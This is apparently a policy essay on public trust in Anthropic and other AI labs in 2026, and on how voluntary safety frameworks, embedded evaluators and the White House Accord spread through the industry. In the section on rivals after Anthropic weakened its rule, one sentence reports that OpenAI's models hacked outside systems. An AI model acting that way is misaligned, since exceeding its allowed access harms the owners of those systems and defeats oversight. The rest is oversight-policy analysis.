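The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because Verasight asked adults of all ages and asked about favourability, not responsibility. Still, the other executives' ratings also suggest that respondents did not single out Amodei. Seventy-five per cent distrusted Sundar Pichai of Google, the same share as Amodei, though Pichai is much less known for warning of catastrophe. Only 35 per cent trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the most trusted of the nine. Laughlin adds that Generation Z trusts consumer brands less than other age groups do.

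The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that grew out of decades of scepticism towards big institutions. This explanation is convenient for him because it puts the fault elsewhere, but these figures fit it fairly well.

### Reputations before and after February 2026

If open reversals damage reputations, Anthropic's should have suffered after 24 February, when it dropped its promise to pause. But it also refused the Pentagon's terms that week, which should have helped its reputation, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the two effects.

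The best-known ranking doesn't allow even that comparison. According to Axios (2026), the market research firm The Harris Poll collected the ratings for the news site between 13 February and 3 March, both before and after the dispute. Axios reports that Anthropic came 15th of 100 companies and OpenAI 68th. But Anthropic was new to the ranking that year (The Washington Times, 2026), so it has no earlier score. OpenAI had also come 68th two years before, in Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), so its Pentagon contract can't explain its low position.

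Harris also asked people to rate only companies they knew. In the survey by Alvarez and colleagues, Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with at most a high school education. The company's excellent rank therefore reflects the opinions of an unusually well-informed minority.

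Morning Consult's continuous tracking covers the whole period. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) rose by 1.4 points, while OpenAI's fell by 2.2. Google's Gemini gained 6 points without any comparable public controversy. In March and April, 73 per cent of adults had no opinion of Anthropic, so its score could hardly have moved far whatever the company did.

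ChatGPT was still the better-liked product in July, when YouGov gave it an "impression" score of 22.4 among people who had heard of it, compared with 15.2 for Claude and 10.4 for the average AI brand. People may judge a chatbot mostly by how well it works and a company by how it behaves, which would explain why Anthropic leads in one ranking and trails in the other.

### What customers did

Customers reacted to the Pentagon dispute within hours. App data in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) show that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT on Saturday 28 February at almost four times Friday's rate. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent. Claude's American downloads grew by 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by about a quarter each day. On 2 March, Claude had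 more daily American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but a few days later the number was only 2 per cent below the previous week's, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. In August, according to YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), ChatGPT was still the most preferred tool among Americans who had recently used generative AI, at 33.7 per cent, and Gemini, not Claude, had gained the most.

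Claude was also growing before the dispute, so some of the new customers would have come anyway. Digiday's *In graphic detail* shows that it ranked 131st among free iPhone apps in the United States on 30 January and was in the top 20 for most of February. Among businesses that pay for generative AI, the share using Anthropic rose from 29 to 56 per cent in the year to March.

Digiday also has scores for how positively people discussed each company between 20 February and 4 March. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's loss was more than twice Anthropic's gain, so the public seems to have punished OpenAI for signing more than it rewarded Anthropic for refusing. Some people probably objected to OpenAI's apparent inconsistency, since it had just endorsed Anthropic's limits, and others to military AI itself.

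Hardly any customers seem to have minded that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause a few days earlier. Digiday attributes this to the public responding to "the fight it can see" rather than the fine print. If so, a safety-branded lab can gain customers even as it loses the trust of specialists who read its policies.

Approval of Anthropic's stand also followed party lines. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March whose side they were on. Anthropic was chosen by 47 per cent and Hegseth by 31 per cent, but 78 per cent of Democrats supported Anthropic, compared with only 14 per cent of Republicans. Many Democrats would presumably have backed almost anyone against Hegseth, so their support isn't strong evidence that they trusted Anthropic to build AI safely.

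### A survey that could find the cause

None of these polls can show that people distrust AI leaders *because* they build what they warn about. Every executive in them runs a company that makes or profits from AI, so the polls include no comparable executive who gave the same warnings but stayed out of the business. A pollster could ask about a professor who shares Amodei's fears, but professors differ from chief executives in too many other ways for that comparison to isolate the cause.

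People also have many other reasons to distrust AI companies. In Laughlin's survey, 38 per cent agreed that AI products threaten jobs and 33 per cent that AI companies collect and misuse personal data. The closest comparison group is large technology companies, which had a net score of −18 when Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies scored −14. If warning about AI and then building it greatly reduced trust, AI companies would probably have scored lower than large technology companies, although many AI companies never warned anyone.

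To measure how much credibility a company loses because it builds the technology it warns about, a pollster could describe an invented company to four random groups, varying whether it had warned about AI and whether it built AI. Every question should allow "don't know" as an answer.

The survey would have to be large. With *n* people in each of the four groups and trust near 50 per cent, the standard error of the estimated penalty (the typical size of its random error) is about 1/√*n*. A survey has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so with 500 people in each group, roughly the size of Politico's poll, it could reliably detect only a penalty of 12.5 points or more. Detecting a 5-point penalty would take about 3,100 people per group, or 12,500 in all.

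Because Anthropic is little known, researchers could run a follow-up with the real company. They could recruit people who had never heard of it and tell all of them that it builds AI, but tell only a random half that it also warns about AI. They could use a second random split to choose who learns that it withdrew its promise to pause. Interviewing everyone again three months later would show whether any loss of trust lasts. Offering them a free month of whichever chatbot they liked would show whether that loss affects their choice.

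## Whether others still take up the rules the AI labs propose

A rule can spread through the AI industry without most voters or customers knowing who proposed it. Rival executives, officials and legislators decide whether to copy it, so their choices are better evidence of a lab's influence than any poll. That evidence isn't conclusive, because several companies may adopt the same rule after a government asks them to or after the same outside experts advise them all.

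### How the 2023 policy spread

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy like the RSP, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have followed. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the RSP, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The coding start-up Magic and the South Korean company Naver published theirs that summer. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI followed in early 2025.

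The dates of the labs' safety policies are at least as strong evidence of government influence as their order is of imitation. Britain asked the leading labs for their safety policies before it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI said then that it was working on one. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul. At that summit, 16 companies promised to publish such policies in time for a third, in Paris in February 2025, and seven of the 11 policies appeared around that deadline.

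When Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it credited the framework that inspired the policy to ARC Evals, an outside non-profit now called METR. METR has since examined models at OpenAI, Google and Meta as well, so the companies' policies may resemble each other partly because they shared an adviser.

Anthropic's own contribution was probably to show that a company could adopt the idea and stay in business. Governments could then ask other companies for something that already existed. This influence was real but smaller than one might infer from the number 11, and OpenAI might have published a policy that winter anyway.

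### From company policy to law

Williams and Freund say these policies became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, clearly resembles them. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and follow what they published. A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's allows 15 days.

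The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must write a framework with tiers of risk, much as Anthropic did in 2023.

In SB 53, California copied the form of Anthropic's RSP without its most demanding part. Under the law, each company chooses its own thresholds and can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and the law did nothing to prevent that. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so a regulator would have little reason to enforce the RSP.

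The European code kept more of the labs' proposed rules. Its signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves. Anthropic, which signed the code in 2025, has removed a version of this stopping rule from its own policy, but it can't rewrite the code alone.

Legislators also took advice from outside the labs. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53. Independent experts led the drafting of the European code, including Bengio, who has influenced the rules without running a frontier lab.

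The laws also affect how much credit Anthropic deserves for its Risk Reports, which it offered partly to make up for the lost promise. Williams and Freund note that the information in them looks broadly consistent with what California and the EU already expect companies to give regulators. The main addition is that the public can read them.

### Who kept their promises to the White House

In July 2023, two months before the RSP, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether each of the 16 companies had kept its promises.

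The study broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was about 53 per cent.

| Share of the 30 items met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
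| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Safety-branded labs scored well, but their leads were small. Each item is worth 3.3 points, so OpenAI beat Anthropic by one item and Anthropic beat Google by one. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, about seven per company, so one-item gaps mean nothing. Anthropic beat Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, LeCun, dismissed the danger, by four items, which is only slightly stronger evidence of a real difference.

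Some individual items do separate the labs that warn most from the others. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, and only they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments listed. But Google and Inflection met the item on empowering their trust and safety teams, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, predicted the scores better than safety branding. Its six members averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The members include some of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to test models and write about it. Some commitments also didn't fit the other companies' work. For example, companies that made no audio or images automatically got the points for watermarking, while some that hardly developed models lost points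 for not describing how they protected their models.

Security against theft was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the average was about 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9 per cent, which is too high to be consistent with their scores for individual companies.) The study counts a lack of disclosure as failure, although a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The scores therefore show how well companies documented their promises, but not whether the promises led them to do anything they would not have done otherwise.

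### After Anthropic weakened its own rule

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that companies which had modelled their policies on the RSP would use the change as an excuse to loosen theirs. They hoped rivals would instead copy Anthropic's Risk Reports and roadmaps. There is little public evidence of what rivals did next, and most of it concerns their openness to outsiders rather than their willingness to pause.

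The commitments of two of the largest rivals were already weaker than they might appear, because they depended partly on what other developers did. Anthropic had widened its own exception for cases where competitors were careless in October 2024. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 likewise said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival.

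The clauses appeared in that order within six months. This may be a less admirable kind of imitation, or three competing companies may have seen the same problem. Either way, OpenAI and Google could relax after February 2026 without changing their documents, so an unchanged document would not show that a company had stayed as strict as before.

When labs make conditional promises, the outcome also depends heavily on where they start. Suppose three labs each promise to keep strong safeguards unless a rival drops them. If all three have strong safeguards at the start, none has a reason to drop them. If each instead promises to adopt strong safeguards once the others have, and all three start with weak ones, they can all keep their word without ever strengthening them. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's change in roughly these terms. Under the old RSP, Anthropic started with stronger safeguards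 and could weaken them, while under the new one it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

The AI labs did not generally retreat from outside scrutiny at the time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR's evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. By November OpenAI was writing "safety cases", structured arguments that its models are safe enough. These resemble the "strong argument" that Anthropic's new policy recommends to the whole industry.

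These are encouraging signs, but a company can show its models to METR and still refuse to stop training them. Managers can also disregard written policies. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* revealed in September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had a safety framework in place throughout this period.

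### Evaluators inside the labs

The clearest case of one lab taking up another's proposal came that same month. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked frontier labs to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would provide the same kind of access. He replied almost at once, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

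But the proposal arrived at a good moment. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the industry, and Coxon had resigned four days earlier. In June President Trump had already ordered officials to design a voluntary system for government review of frontier models, and the main labs accepted it at a White House meeting in early August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the terms. Altman may have welcomed Amodei's idea partly because some form of outside inspection already looked hard to avoid.

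On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use
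- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions that the measures could later become law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The White House distrusted Anthropic but still endorsed something close to the company's proposal, though an ordinary visiting auditor might be enough to meet the Accord's terms.

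Anthropic has carried out the proposal most fully. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

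Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate. METR, a non-profit, fits that kind of independence more easily than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation.

OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms show how far its version differs from Anthropic's:

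| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", according to Anthropic | Limited by agreed rules | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company can remove from reports | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
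| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | How redactions affected their conclusions | What access they requested and whether OpenAI refused |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Disagreements can go as far as the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, which will also receive the full findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

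The assessors' limited access to staff is another weak point. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

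OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, a point Anthropic had also made. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the evaluation's limits publicly as essential to the agreement. That right is useful because readers will at least know what the evaluators could not examine.

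Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that the programme exists and thinks the assessors are well chosen, though Goodfire's role looks to him much like contract work. He also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's earlier pledge. OpenAI's announcement left out that pledge and said the company was living up to the White House Accord. If Mowshowitz is right, the Accord unintentionally gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet by turning Amodei's proposal into a weaker promise that everyone could sign.

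Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI accepted outside auditors when they signed the Accord, but signing did not place any evaluators in their offices. Google and Meta had at least given METR access to internal models earlier in the year, months before Amodei's essay. Some of what now looks like a response to Anthropic had therefore already begun, and it too involved METR.

Even employee-like access does not let evaluators publish freely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

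### The leaked bill

Anthropic had less success with legislation. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if no careful company can risk stopping alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress by October, and Politico published the draft on the 16th.

The Next Web reported that the draft bill would have relied on outside evaluators without requiring them to hold a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

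Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, for understandable reasons. A company that can hire an unlicensed evaluator may choose a lenient one. A government that has to prove imminent catastrophe needs evidence held mostly by the company, and may get it too late. Overriding state laws could also have weakened the safety rules that California and New York had just passed, one of which Anthropic had supported.

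Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Within days, Calvin listed his grievances and Amodei partly conceded.

On 30 November Amodei published what he called "an early outline" of legislation that is closer to what the advocates wanted. It would let regulators act before a catastrophe was imminent and leave states free to go further in most areas. But the October dispute was largely about wording, and it is easier to agree on an outline than on a bill. Anthropic has not yet shown that it will put the same terms into the text it gives Congress.

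The advocates may have influenced Anthropic more than Anthropic influenced them here, since the outline differs from the leaked draft on points the advocates had criticised.

### What a place at the frontier was worth

Anthropic released its most widely copied proposal, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), before it led the field. In September 2023 its best model was Claude 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, yet companies and governments on three continents used the RSP as a template. This supports Amodei's footnote that the race to the top can work even when the company setting the example isn't in the lead. It also suggests that leading adds less influence than his argument requires.

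It was more valuable that Anthropic was a frontier lab at all. METR could propose safety policies and embedded evaluators, but it had no models of its own to restrict or inspect, so some company had to adopt these measures first. Anthropic did so twice, and OpenAI followed both times. A company with a minor chatbot could have made the same promises in 2023 or 2026, but Altman would have had much less reason to respond to it.

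The least burdensome rules spread most easily. Other companies were willing to write frameworks, publish reports and admit auditors on terms they controlled, but they were less willing to promise unconditionally to stop. Anthropic itself gave up its general promise to pause. An economist would expect roughly this pattern with any voluntary standard, and it would probably have happened even if Anthropic had never been accused of hypocrisy.

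Anthropic builds the technology it warns about, but rival labs have shown little sign of rejecting its ideas for that reason. They build the technology too, so they are badly placed to object. The White House attacked the company for much of the year and still adopted a version of its proposal for outside evaluators. In both cases the decision seems to have depended more on how burdensome the rule would be than on what anyone thought of Amodei.

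Anthropic lost more influence with safety advocates, who had the most reason to support a bill regulating frontier AI. They objected to specific clauses and might have opposed the same text if Meta had written it. But many had also lost confidence in Anthropic after it weakened the RSP, so they were less willing to assume the clauses were carelessly drafted. Their distrust matters more for a law than for a voluntary pledge. Altman can copy an evaluator programme without asking them, but a member of Congress who wants to know whether a company's bill is strong enough is likely to ask people like Calvin.
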